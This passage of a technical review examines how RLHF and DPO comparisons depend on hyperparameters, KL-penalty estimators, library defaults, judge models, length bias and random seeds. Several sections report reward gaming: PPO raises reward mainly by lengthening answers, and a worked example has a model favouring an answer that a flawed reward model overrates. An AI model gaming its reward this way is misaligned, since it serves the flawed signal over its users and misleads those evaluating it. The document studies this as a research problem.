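Gorbatovski and colleagues compare only training on fixed pairs and do not extend their conclusions to training on newly generated answers. The work on PPO suggests that training on new answers may matter more than the choice of loss.

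Automatic judges scored all the chat and summary results, so a bias toward the style of pairwise-trained models would look like better quality. Mathematics problems with checkable answers avoid this bias. On those problems, pairwise and pointwise losses did about equally well with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At 14 billion parameters, all four pairwise losses had higher averages than all four pointwise ones, but the gap between the weakest pairwise loss (31.5%) and the strongest pointwise loss (31.0%) was small.

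Finally, the study compares each loss at its best hyperparameter setting, which is the right comparison for a team with the resources to search for that setting. Others may care more about how a loss performs at an ordinary setting. For this reason, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, object to the usual focus on the best result of a grid search. They found that DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO performed similarly at their best settings, but length-normalized DPO was more stable across settings.

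### One default setting for each method

A comparison can still favor some methods over others when none of them is tuned. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with DPO and 19 variants, using one setting and five runs for each. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for 19 tests, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

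Li reports using each method's published defaults, but SimPO ran at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, while Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. The target margin on the average log-probability is $\gamma/\beta$, which is 5 here and at most 0.75 in the recommended range. To meet it, the tokens of the chosen answer would have to be about $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as those of the rejected one. SimPO's last place may therefore be a fact about this setting. (With the same setting, SimPO was the best method at 7 billion parameters, so the setting may not be the whole story.)

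The finding that no variant beat DPO is also weaker than it sounds. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points over DPO did not pass the corrected threshold. But DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, and if the variants were about as noisy, a real improvement would have to exceed five points to have an 80% chance of passing.

### How much DPO's own settings matter

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how much the results of DPO alone depend on tuning. On a grid of 16 learning rates and values of $\beta$ for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best setting would beat the worst in about 85% of comparisons. DPO's improvement over the fine-tuned model corresponds to a win rate of 73%, and the worst settings left the model worse than before DPO. Good settings did not transfer reliably to other model sizes or data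 sets. The best learning rate was $4 \times 10^{-7}$ on chat evaluations and five times as high on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

New variants are still published with much less thorough comparisons. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one comparison with DPO as fair because both methods used the same settings, borrowed from Zephyr, which has a different base model. Using identical settings isolates the effect of changing the loss, but only for that combination of settings. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), the win rate of one new method ranged from 2.4% to 23.5% across five values of its own parameter, and the main experiments used the best value. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports sensitivity tests from a single seed and discloses that its confidence intervals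 do not adjust for the choice of settings.

A fair search can take less compute than the full grids. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings was already informative after 20% to 30% of training, so a team could drop most of the poor settings early, both for its own method and for DPO. Using validation loss takes even less compute, but it was a poor way to choose settings. For the smallest model, it led to the setting that did worst on the chat benchmarks.

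## How the penalty for moving away from the reference model is computed

PPO and GRPO code has to estimate a KL divergence, unlike DPO code, because DPO builds the reference model into its loss. There are several ways to compute the estimate. Two programs with the same $\beta$ can apply penalties of very different strength, and one version of the penalty has no effect on average.

### One token, two estimates

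The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is an average over every answer the model could generate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Programs therefore estimate the average from the few answers that the model has generated, and add up one estimate per token. At each position, most programs use only the probability of the sampled token, because comparing the two models over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory.

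Two estimators are in common use, and their names come from a blog post by John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors. Write $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)/\pi(y_t)$ for the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. Then

$$\text{K1} = -\log u, \qquad \text{K3} = u - 1 - \log u.$$

Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the current model gives it 0.5. Then $u = 0.8$, K1 is about 0.223 and K3 is about 0.023, almost ten times smaller. If there is only one other possible token, its probability has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, which gives a K1 of −0.182 and a K3 of 0.018. The current model picks each token half the time, so both estimators average 0.0204, which is the true divergence. K1 takes large positive and negative values, while K3 is never negative and in this example varies about 70 times less. The extra $u - 1$ in K3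 averages zero, so it reduces noise without changing the mean.

Small changes to an unbiased estimator can make it biased. AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for RLHF research, sets negative values of K1 to zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) points out that this reduces the noise but biases the estimate. In the two-token example, the average estimate would be 0.112, more than five times the true divergence.

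### In the reward or in the loss

Training uses the gradient of the divergence, and an estimate of the divergence that is correct on average can still have the wrong gradient. The gradient also depends on where the program uses the estimate.

OpenAI's early RLHF work put the penalty in the reward. The program subtracts $\beta$ times the estimate from the score and treats the result as a fixed number, like any other reward. GRPO popularized putting the estimate in the loss instead, where the program differentiates it directly.

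Write $\hat K(y)$ for the estimate on an answer $y$. Its average is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat K(y)$, and both factors depend on the model's weights. The product rule, together with $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, gives

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat K(y) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \hat K(y)\big]}_{\text{estimate in the loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat K(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]}_{\text{estimate in the reward}}.$$

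The first term covers how the estimate changes for a given answer, and the second covers how often the model gives that answer. Each placement computes only one of them.

For K1 in the loss, the calculation is short. The reference model is fixed, so its gradient is zero, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\,\text{K1}] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

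The gradient no longer depends on the reference model, and it averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one. A paper can therefore report a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ that only adds noise to training. The problem won't show up in the training log, since K1 still measures the divergence correctly. Researchers who ran an ablation would find that $\beta$ makes little difference, and they might conclude that RLHF does not need a KL penalty even though they had never applied an effective one.

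The average gradient of K1 is zero only while the answers come from the current model. If a program reuses the same batch after an update, the answers come from a slightly older version, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The average gradient is then $-\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)$, so training pushes the model away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, regardless of where the reference model is.

Because the first term is zero for K1, the second term must be the whole gradient. K1 in the reward is therefore correct.

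### What K3 in the loss optimizes

The gradient of K3 is $(1-u)\,\nabla\log\pi$. The part without $u$ averages zero, as before, and the rest gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\,\text{K3}] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The stated objective penalizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the current model's answers, but K3 in the loss penalizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference model's answers. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the regularizing effect of K3 incidental because it comes entirely from the $u - 1$ term, which is included only to reduce noise.

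The table shows how much this matters in the two-token example. It gives the average gradient of the penalty with respect to the token's logit (the raw score that the network turns into a probability), with the reference probability fixed at 0.4. Where the value is positive, the penalty pulls the token's probability back towards 0.4, and where it is negative, the penalty pushes it further away.

| Configuration | Current probability 0.5 | Current probability 0.9 |
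|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | 0.101 | 0.234 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.001 | −0.266 |

K3 in the loss pulls the model toward the reference with almost exactly the right strength when the two are close. Further away, the pull is about twice as strong as it should be in this example, and too weak in others. K3 in the reward provides almost no penalty at first, then pushes the model away from the reference. This reversal happens because K3 is very large for a token that has a much higher probability under the reference model than under the current one. In the reward, that large value is a penalty for choosing the token, so training makes the token even rarer.

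AlpacaFarm's version of K1 also changes the gradient. Although it overstates the divergence, its gradient in the reward would be about half as strong as the correct penalty's at 0.5 and about a third as strong at 0.9.

Reversing the divergence also changes which model maximizes the objective. Suppose a reward model overrates one strange answer, giving it a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, and the reference model would produce that answer once in a million tries. With $\beta = 0.1$, the stated objective is highest when the model gives the strange answer about 2% of the time, while the reversed version is highest at 90%. The reversed divergence gives the strange answer almost no weight because the reference model almost never produces it.

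This example treats the answer as a single choice. Tang and Munos show that applying K3 token by token to a long answer does not give the gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers. Penalties in the loss also usually ignore how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. A real run might also never sample an answer that rare. Only experiments can show how far a model moves toward the calculated result for either objective.

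### Four configurations on mathematics problems

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models with all four configurations, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 7,500 MATH training problems, and $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The current model generated every answer, and the rewards were verifiable.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
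|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| K3 in the loss | Gradient of the reversed divergence, token by token | Stable |

When runs with K1 in the loss were stable, they performed like runs without a penalty, as the derivation predicts. Shah and colleagues plausibly suggest that K1's noise caused the unstable runs. But the noise grows with $\beta$, and Llama was unstable at $\beta = 0.05$ and stable at $\beta = 0.1$, so chance probably also played a part. The paper's text describes the Qwen run at $\beta = 0.1$ as stable, but a figure caption describes it as unstable.

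They then compared the two stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. They averaged 32 answers per question over three seeds, though they don't make clear whether the seeds stand for separate training runs or only for repeated sampling. K1 in the reward did better for both models:

| Model | Gain on mathematics | Gain on science questions |
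|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, $\beta = 0.05$ | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so an improvement of 19.06% would raise a score of 40% to about 47.6%. They are large for a choice that many papers don't report. But the models benefit in different areas. *What Broke & Why* recommends K1 in the reward because of its large advantage outside the training domain, a reason that fits the Qwen result much better than the Llama one.

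A further experiment supports the explanation based on the gradient. Putting an estimate in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the product rule, which gives even K3 the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at $\beta = 0.1$. K3 in both places beat K3 in the loss alone, and it did best of all on the science questions.

A weakness of the comparison is that it holds $\beta$ equal but not the strength of the penalty. K3 in the loss can impose a stronger penalty than K1 in the reward at the same $\beta$, and both configurations did better as $\beta$ fell. Some of K3's disadvantage may therefore come from too strong a penalty, which a lower $\beta$ would fix. The best $\beta$ was the lowest nonzero value on the grid, so both configurations may not have reached their optimum. On a separate task, predicting the inputs and outputs of short programs,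 a Qwen3 model did best with no penalty.

Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which the answers come from a version of the model that is several updates old. None of the four configurations has the correct gradient in this setting. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and $\beta = 0.005$, two configurations kept training stable: K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss. Training was unstable with the other two and with no penalty. The penalty was useful here, although it was unnecessary on the programming task.

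### Small and large distances from the reference

Tang and Munos had found smaller differences between the estimators a few months earlier. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same MATH problems, also with verifiable rewards, and plotted the training reward against the KL divergence. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves. K1 in the loss produced the highest divergence at a given reward.

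This appears to conflict with the 15.94% gain for Llama. One likely reason is that Tang and Munos compared the methods at equal divergence, while Shah and colleagues compared them at equal $\beta$. If K3 in the loss differs mainly in the strength of its penalty, it will look worse at equal $\beta$ and about the same at equal divergence. The two studies also measured different things, since Tang and Munos looked at reward during training rather than results on new questions.

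Tang and Munos attribute the similar curves to the model staying close to its reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal. To test a larger distance, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence between them. The correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while using K3 in the loss made little progress. Gradients that accounted for later tokens did better still. The experiment is good evidence that the choice matters at large distances, but imitation has no reward to maximize, so we can learn little from it about how much the wrong choice would harm an RLHF model.

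None of these studies measured the effect under a learned reward, where it may well be larger because the model can exploit the reward model's errors.

### Corrections to GRPO

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related problem in GRPO's KL term. GRPO often makes several updates on one batch of answers sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, but the KL term is computed as if the answers came from the current model. The usual fix is to multiply each token's estimate by $\rho_t$, the probability ratio from PPO's objective.

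The weight $\rho_t$ also corrects the gradient. Differentiating its product with K3 gives the same two terms as before, one from K3 and one from $\rho_t$. In the table of gradients, adding the two K3 rows gives the correct values, such as $0.500 - 0.266 = 0.234$. The correction works even on fresh answers, where $\rho_t$ equals 1, because its gradient isn't zero. However, it applies to each token separately and still leaves out the effect on later tokens.

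Zhang and colleagues report scores up to 6 percentage points higher than those of DAPO, a GRPO variant, on two editions of the AIME competition. Their method also changes the clipping and updates the reference model during training, so the gain does not measure the weight's contribution.

DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, adopted the same weight in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). DeepSeek reports that the correction helps training converge stably, and that the old version was worst for tokens that had become much less likely than they were under the reference model. If such a token's probability has fallen from 0.6 to 0.01, K3 multiplies its gradient by 59, whereas a correct estimate would multiply it by about 4. When a paper describes its method as "GRPO with a KL penalty", the phrase could now refer to either version.

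Another fix uses the estimator K2, which is half the square of $\log u$. Its estimate of the divergence is slightly off (0.0208 instead of 0.0204 in the two-token example), but in the loss it gives the correct gradient for each token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a hybrid that logs the value of K3 and trains on the gradient of K2. With several updates per batch, K2's gradient also becomes biased, though generally less than that of K1 or K3.

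K2 also avoids very large values. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies the penalty to whole answers because diffusion language models don't write one token after another. If an answer's log-probability is 10 below the reference model's, K2 is 50 and K3 is about 22,000. In a test on Sudoku puzzles, the model learned stably only with K2.

### Cutting off the log ratio

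Some programs clip the log ratio between the two models at a limit $\tau$, so that a few extreme answers can't dominate the penalty. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses the drawbacks of this clipping. Its theory concerns RLHF with a learned reward, which the experiments above did not use.

Write $\ell$ for the log ratio of a whole answer and $\ell^\tau$ for its clipped value. Clipping changes the objective by at most

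$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\ell - \ell^{\tau}|\,\big].$$

Using more prompts or answers does not reduce this error, because the program is maximizing a different quantity. In the earlier example, raising the strange answer's probability from one in a million to 90% gives it a log ratio of 13.7 and a penalty of 1.37 at $\beta = 0.1$, which outweighs its reward of 1. With $\tau = 5$, the penalty cannot exceed 0.5, so the reward outweighs it and training favors the strange answer.

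A low limit does reduce sampling noise, so Tang and colleagues look for the $\tau$ that minimizes their bound on the total error. With $n$ prompts, $K$ answers to each and a confidence level of $1-\delta$, the program should clip a fraction

$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)$$

of the answers. For 1,000 prompts with four answers each and 95% confidence, that is about 14%. For 10,000 prompts it is about 4%. A fixed limit that suits a small run will therefore be too strict for a large one. The rule minimizes a worst-case bound on how well a finite sample measures a model, which need not give the best limit for training one.

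### Library defaults and a reported beta

Most researchers don't write this code themselves, so their penalty often depends on the defaults of a library. verl's *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, which documents the TRL library, give these:

| Library and placement | Estimator | Default coefficient | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl, in the loss | K3 | 0.001 | No |
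| verl, in the reward | K1 | 0.005 or 0.001 | No |
| TRL's GRPO, in the loss | K3 | 0 | No |

verl's documentation gives two values for the reward coefficient, one in the sample file and one in the description. verl and TRL both offer corrections, but users have to turn them on. In verl, adding a plus sign to the estimator's name switches to the gradient of K2. TRL has a bias-correction option.

EasyDeL sets GRPO's $\beta$ to 0.04 by default, so a team that moved an otherwise unchanged GRPO script from EasyDeL to TRL without setting $\beta$ would lose the penalty. The sample settings in ModelScope's *Configuration Guide* use K2 in the loss, and the default for any omitted setting depends on the chosen algorithm.

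Hugging Face justifies its default of no KL penalty by citing several studies in which GRPO worked without one. Those studies are about reasoning, where answers can be checked automatically. An automatic check is much harder to exploit than a reward model, so the studies are weak grounds for leaving out the penalty in RLHF.

A paper may not report the value of $\beta$. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives settings for reproducing GSPO, another GRPO variant. It takes the clipping limit from the GSPO paper but $\beta = 0$ from a comment on a GitHub pull request.

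A reported $\beta$ of 0 means there was no penalty, but a nonzero value such as $\beta = 0.05$ is not enough to determine the penalty's effect. The penalty may have had the correct gradient, the reversed one or none, and its strength also depends on the scale of the rewards and, in GRPO, on the group normalization. Comparing PPO with GRPO at the same $\beta$ usually means comparing K1 in the reward with K3 in the loss, so some of the difference in their results may come from the penalty.

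Naming the library and its version helps if the authors also list the settings they changed. Reporting the measured divergence at the end of training is more useful, because it shows how far the model moved regardless of which penalty the program applied. If the divergence falls when the authors raise $\beta$, the penalty had at least some effect. TRL logs the divergence only when $\beta$ is above zero, so teams that train with its defaults won't have it unless they compute it themselves.

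## Judges, response length and random seeds in the evaluation

Two teams that train identical models can still report different results, because after training they must choose a checkpoint, a benchmark, a sampling temperature (higher values make the model's answers more varied), a judge model, the judge's instructions and the number of seeds to average over. Three checkpoints, three benchmarks, two temperatures, three judges and two judging prompts already allow $3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 = 108$ win rates for one training run. Papers often fix most of these choices. For example, *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several variants of DPO, sampled every model's AlpacaEval answers at a temperature of 0.7. Even a shared temperature may suit some models better than others.

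### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much PPO improves answers apart from making them longer. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference data sets: WebGPT (general questions, labeled by people), Stack (technical questions, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogue with synthetic preferences). They then sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bucket. If $w_b$ is the share of answers in bucket $b$, the gain at equal length is

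$$G = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\big),$$

where SFT stands for the supervised model. The rest of the reward gain comes from moving to longer buckets.

| Data set | Mean tokens, before and after PPO | Gain due to length | Same, with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 98% | 85% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 47% | 44% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 73% | 81% |

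The 98% figure is less reliable than it looks because few answers after standard PPO on WebGPT were as short as the original ones, so few length buckets allowed a comparison. The stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, so 85% is probably the better estimate.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

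with a target length $L$ for each data set. Simulated judges preferred the resulting models to the supervised ones 56%, 59% and 64% of the time. Ordinary PPO scored 58%, 58% and 63%. With 500 prompts per data set, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the learned reward had no detectable advantage over counting tokens.

The WebGPT results don't fit the explanation that the judges simply liked long answers. The model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the supervised model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Without a KL penalty, the length-trained model averaged 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model lengthened its answers with more description instead. Training for length can therefore improve answers somewhat. The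 more damaging finding is that the WebGPT reward model matched 61.5% of held-out preferences, but after the team balanced its training data for length, it matched only 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

One attempt to limit length normalized the rewards with a running mean and standard deviation. On WebGPT this cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges rated the result about level with standard PPO (a 49% win rate). On RLCD the win rate against standard PPO fell to 41%. Reward whitening had also shortened the summaries in the reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work.

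### What length control adjusts

AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark behind many of the DPO comparisons, has 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer $z_m$ with a baseline answer $z_b$, also from GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They first fit a regression to the judge's preferences:

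$$P(z_m \succ z_b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The $\theta$ terms stand for the overall quality of each model, $\gamma_x$ for the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $s$ for the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The length term is then set to zero, and the predicted probabilities are averaged over all 805 instructions.

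Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, but its answer to some instruction is one standard deviation longer. With $\phi_m = 0.8$, the length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1) \approx 0.61$, so the judge prefers the longer answer 65% of the time, while the length-controlled win rate is 50%.

The adjustment raised the score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which writes short answers, from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, increased from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the improvement). But those models differ widely in quality, and a benchmark that ranks them well can still be unreliable for judging which of two losses produced a slightly better model from the same base.

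Dubois and colleagues also told several models to be either concise or as detailed as possible, and measured how far the win rate moved:

| Model | Ordinary win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |

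The swing shrank from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 14 to 12 and from 15 to 12 for the next two models, and it grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues emphasize that the spread fell relative to the scores, from 25% to 10%, but part of that drop occurred because the scores rose. Papers base their claims on gaps in points, and SimPO's original lead over DPO was only 3.8 to 6.4 points.

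Some of the remaining swing may reflect real differences in quality, because shorter answers can leave out something useful. The regression cannot separate useful detail from padding. It also does not adjust for lists, formatting or anything else a judge might like. If one model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, the equal-length estimate is an extrapolation.

### A different judge

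Controlling for response length also does not stop the results from depending on the choice of judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten judge models, varying the prompts, the rating scales and the amount of reasoning. In one task, the judges decided whether each of 600 answers to hard questions matched the correct answer. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, but their leniency, the share of a judge's errors that wrongly accept an answer, differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models.

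That sounds worse than it is, since there are few errors to share out. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600. A strict judge might wrongly accept 4 answers and wrongly reject 17, which makes the tested model look about two points worse than it is. A lenient one might accept 16 and reject 5, which makes it look about two points better. So two judges with the same excellent accuracy can differ by four points on the same answers. (The accuracy figure is probably a little generous, because the judges' own near-unanimous votes supplied most of the labels.)

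These judges were given the correct answer, which judges of open-ended replies don't have. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that design choices mattered more for subjective tasks, such as rating how toxic a sentence is. They also cite a survey that found fewer than 8% of text-generation studies using a model as a judge explicitly validated it against human judgments.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, works out how much each part of an evaluation adds to the error. Leaving out interactions and repeat noise, the variance of an average score is roughly

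$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}$$

for $N$ test items, $V$ wordings of the judging prompt and $M$ judges. Papers usually report an interval based on the first term alone. Adding test items shrinks that term and does nothing to the other two, so a large evaluation with one judge gives a narrow interval around that judge's opinion. With data from Chatbot Arena, Messing found that the usual 95% interval from one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time once there were 2,000 comparisons.

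On a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for under 0.5% by itself, but its interaction with the choice of judge accounted for 12.4%. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes a dispute over how much prompt sensitivity matters. Some researchers attribute much of this sensitivity to programs that score answers by rigid matching, and find that using a model as the judge reduces it.

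Part of this error cancels when two training methods are compared. A judge that is equally lenient to both raises both scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The gap changes when a judge favors one method's style over the other's, and Messing's model has no term for that interaction. An RLHF researcher therefore cannot use his percentages to estimate how much a comparison would change with another judge, but can measure the change directly by running another judge on the saved answers.

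Even the rule for counting ties can affect results. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) covers over a million verdicts from six judges and measures how accuracy changes when a judge samples its verdicts at a lower temperature. For a Qwen judge, the lower temperature produced more ties, and changing only how ties counted shifted the estimated effect by 9.84 points. Papers that report a win rate do not always say how they handled ties.

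A judge's scores for the same answers also vary between runs, though this usually adds less noise. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ran GPT-4o Mini ten times on 200 examples per task. The resulting intervals were small compared with the full range of scores but about as wide as the typical gap between neighboring models.

### Thirty questions and twenty seeds

Scores on mathematics tests can vary widely with the random seed used to sample answers, even though these tests need no judge of style. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine already trained models 20 times each, changing only this seed. Scores on the 2024 AIME competition, which has 30 questions, varied by up to 15 points between seeds.

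The paper describes the 5-to-15-point spread as a standard deviation, but 15 is more likely a range. If the answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation of a score on 30 questions cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.25/30} \approx 9.1$ points, and the largest in the paper's main results for this test is 8.9. Even a standard deviation of about 9 points is very large for a field in which single runs have decided rankings.

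Changing the temperature also moved some scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on five computing clusters moved its score by up to 8 points, though seed noise alone would produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of five ten-seed averages. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best temperature separately for each model, which avoids handicapping a model with an unsuitable setting. But picking the best of eleven temperatures on the test itself adds another search to the tuning budget.

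They then re-evaluated published models with one standard procedure, using ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH-500. These are the gains over each model's starting point, in percentage points:

| Model after reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 (1.5B) | 2.6 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| FastCuRL (1.5B) | 7.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | 8.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
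| LIMR (7B) | 10.0 | −0.9 | 12.2 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | 7.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for any of its three versions. Hochlehnert and colleagues did confirm DeepScaleR's gain on both editions of AIME. They found that LIMR and Oat-Zero (which Liu and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO) improved on the 2024 questions but not on the newer ones, and they interpreted this as overfitting. Memorized test questions could produce the same pattern.

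The starting score deserves as much attention as the gain, because it can differ between evaluations of the same model. LIMR and Oat-Zero were both trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 64.3% on MATH-500 in this evaluation. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% for the same model on the same problems in their study of random rewards. After training, Oat-Zero scored 79.4% here, close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues reported for training with correct rewards. The gain was therefore 15 points in this evaluation and 29 points in theirs.

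### Test prompts and training runs

Only some of this applies to preference win rates. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points and one AlpacaEval instruction about 0.12, so resampling the answers should change a win rate much less. Win rates are still sensitive to temperature, prompt format and length limits, because these settings change the answers that the judge reads. The judge also adds a source of error that mathematics tests lack, and win rates depend on one fixed set of baseline answers.

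Error bars on win rates usually measure only how much the result would change with a different set of test prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates that uncertainty from the noise in generating answers. Suppose two models each give the same answers on every run, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52. Rerunning them on those questions will always give 50 and 52, but another hundred questions could easily reverse the order, so averaging over seeds cannot replace a large test set.

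Comparing two models question by question makes smaller differences detectable, because similar models tend to fail on the same questions. Wang calculates that a difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must reach about 11 points to be significant if the two scores are treated as unrelated. If the comparison is made question by question and each model's answers to a question are averaged, 2 to 4 points are enough.

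None of this measures how much the result would change if the researchers trained the model again. For a comparison of two methods with $S$ training runs each, that uncertainty adds a term to the variance of the gap:

$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{N} + \frac{2\,\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation of the gap across test prompts. Suppose the prompts alone give a standard error of 1 point, and retraining moves each method's score by a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run per method, the true standard error is $\sqrt{1 + 4.5} \approx 2.3$ points, more than twice what the paper would report. Doubling the number of prompts lowers it only to 2.2, while using four runs per method lowers it to about 1.5.

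How large is $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ in practice? Half of the four small summarization runs by Huang and colleagues failed, and recent studies with repeated training disagree widely:

- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs that differed only in their seed was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually quote.
- *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, includes two SimPO runs that both scored 57.2%. Two runs with KTO, another preference method, scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and 35.0% and 41.5% on problems with four events.
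- For *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), researchers trained code models three times per setting. The standard deviation was under 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and up to about 1 point at 7 billion, and the settings kept their order every time.
- *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs, no more than the noise from resampling answers.

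*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also reports that DPO was generally less sensitive to the seed than the other training methods it covers. Seed sensitivity varies too widely for a team to safely rely on another study's estimate of it.

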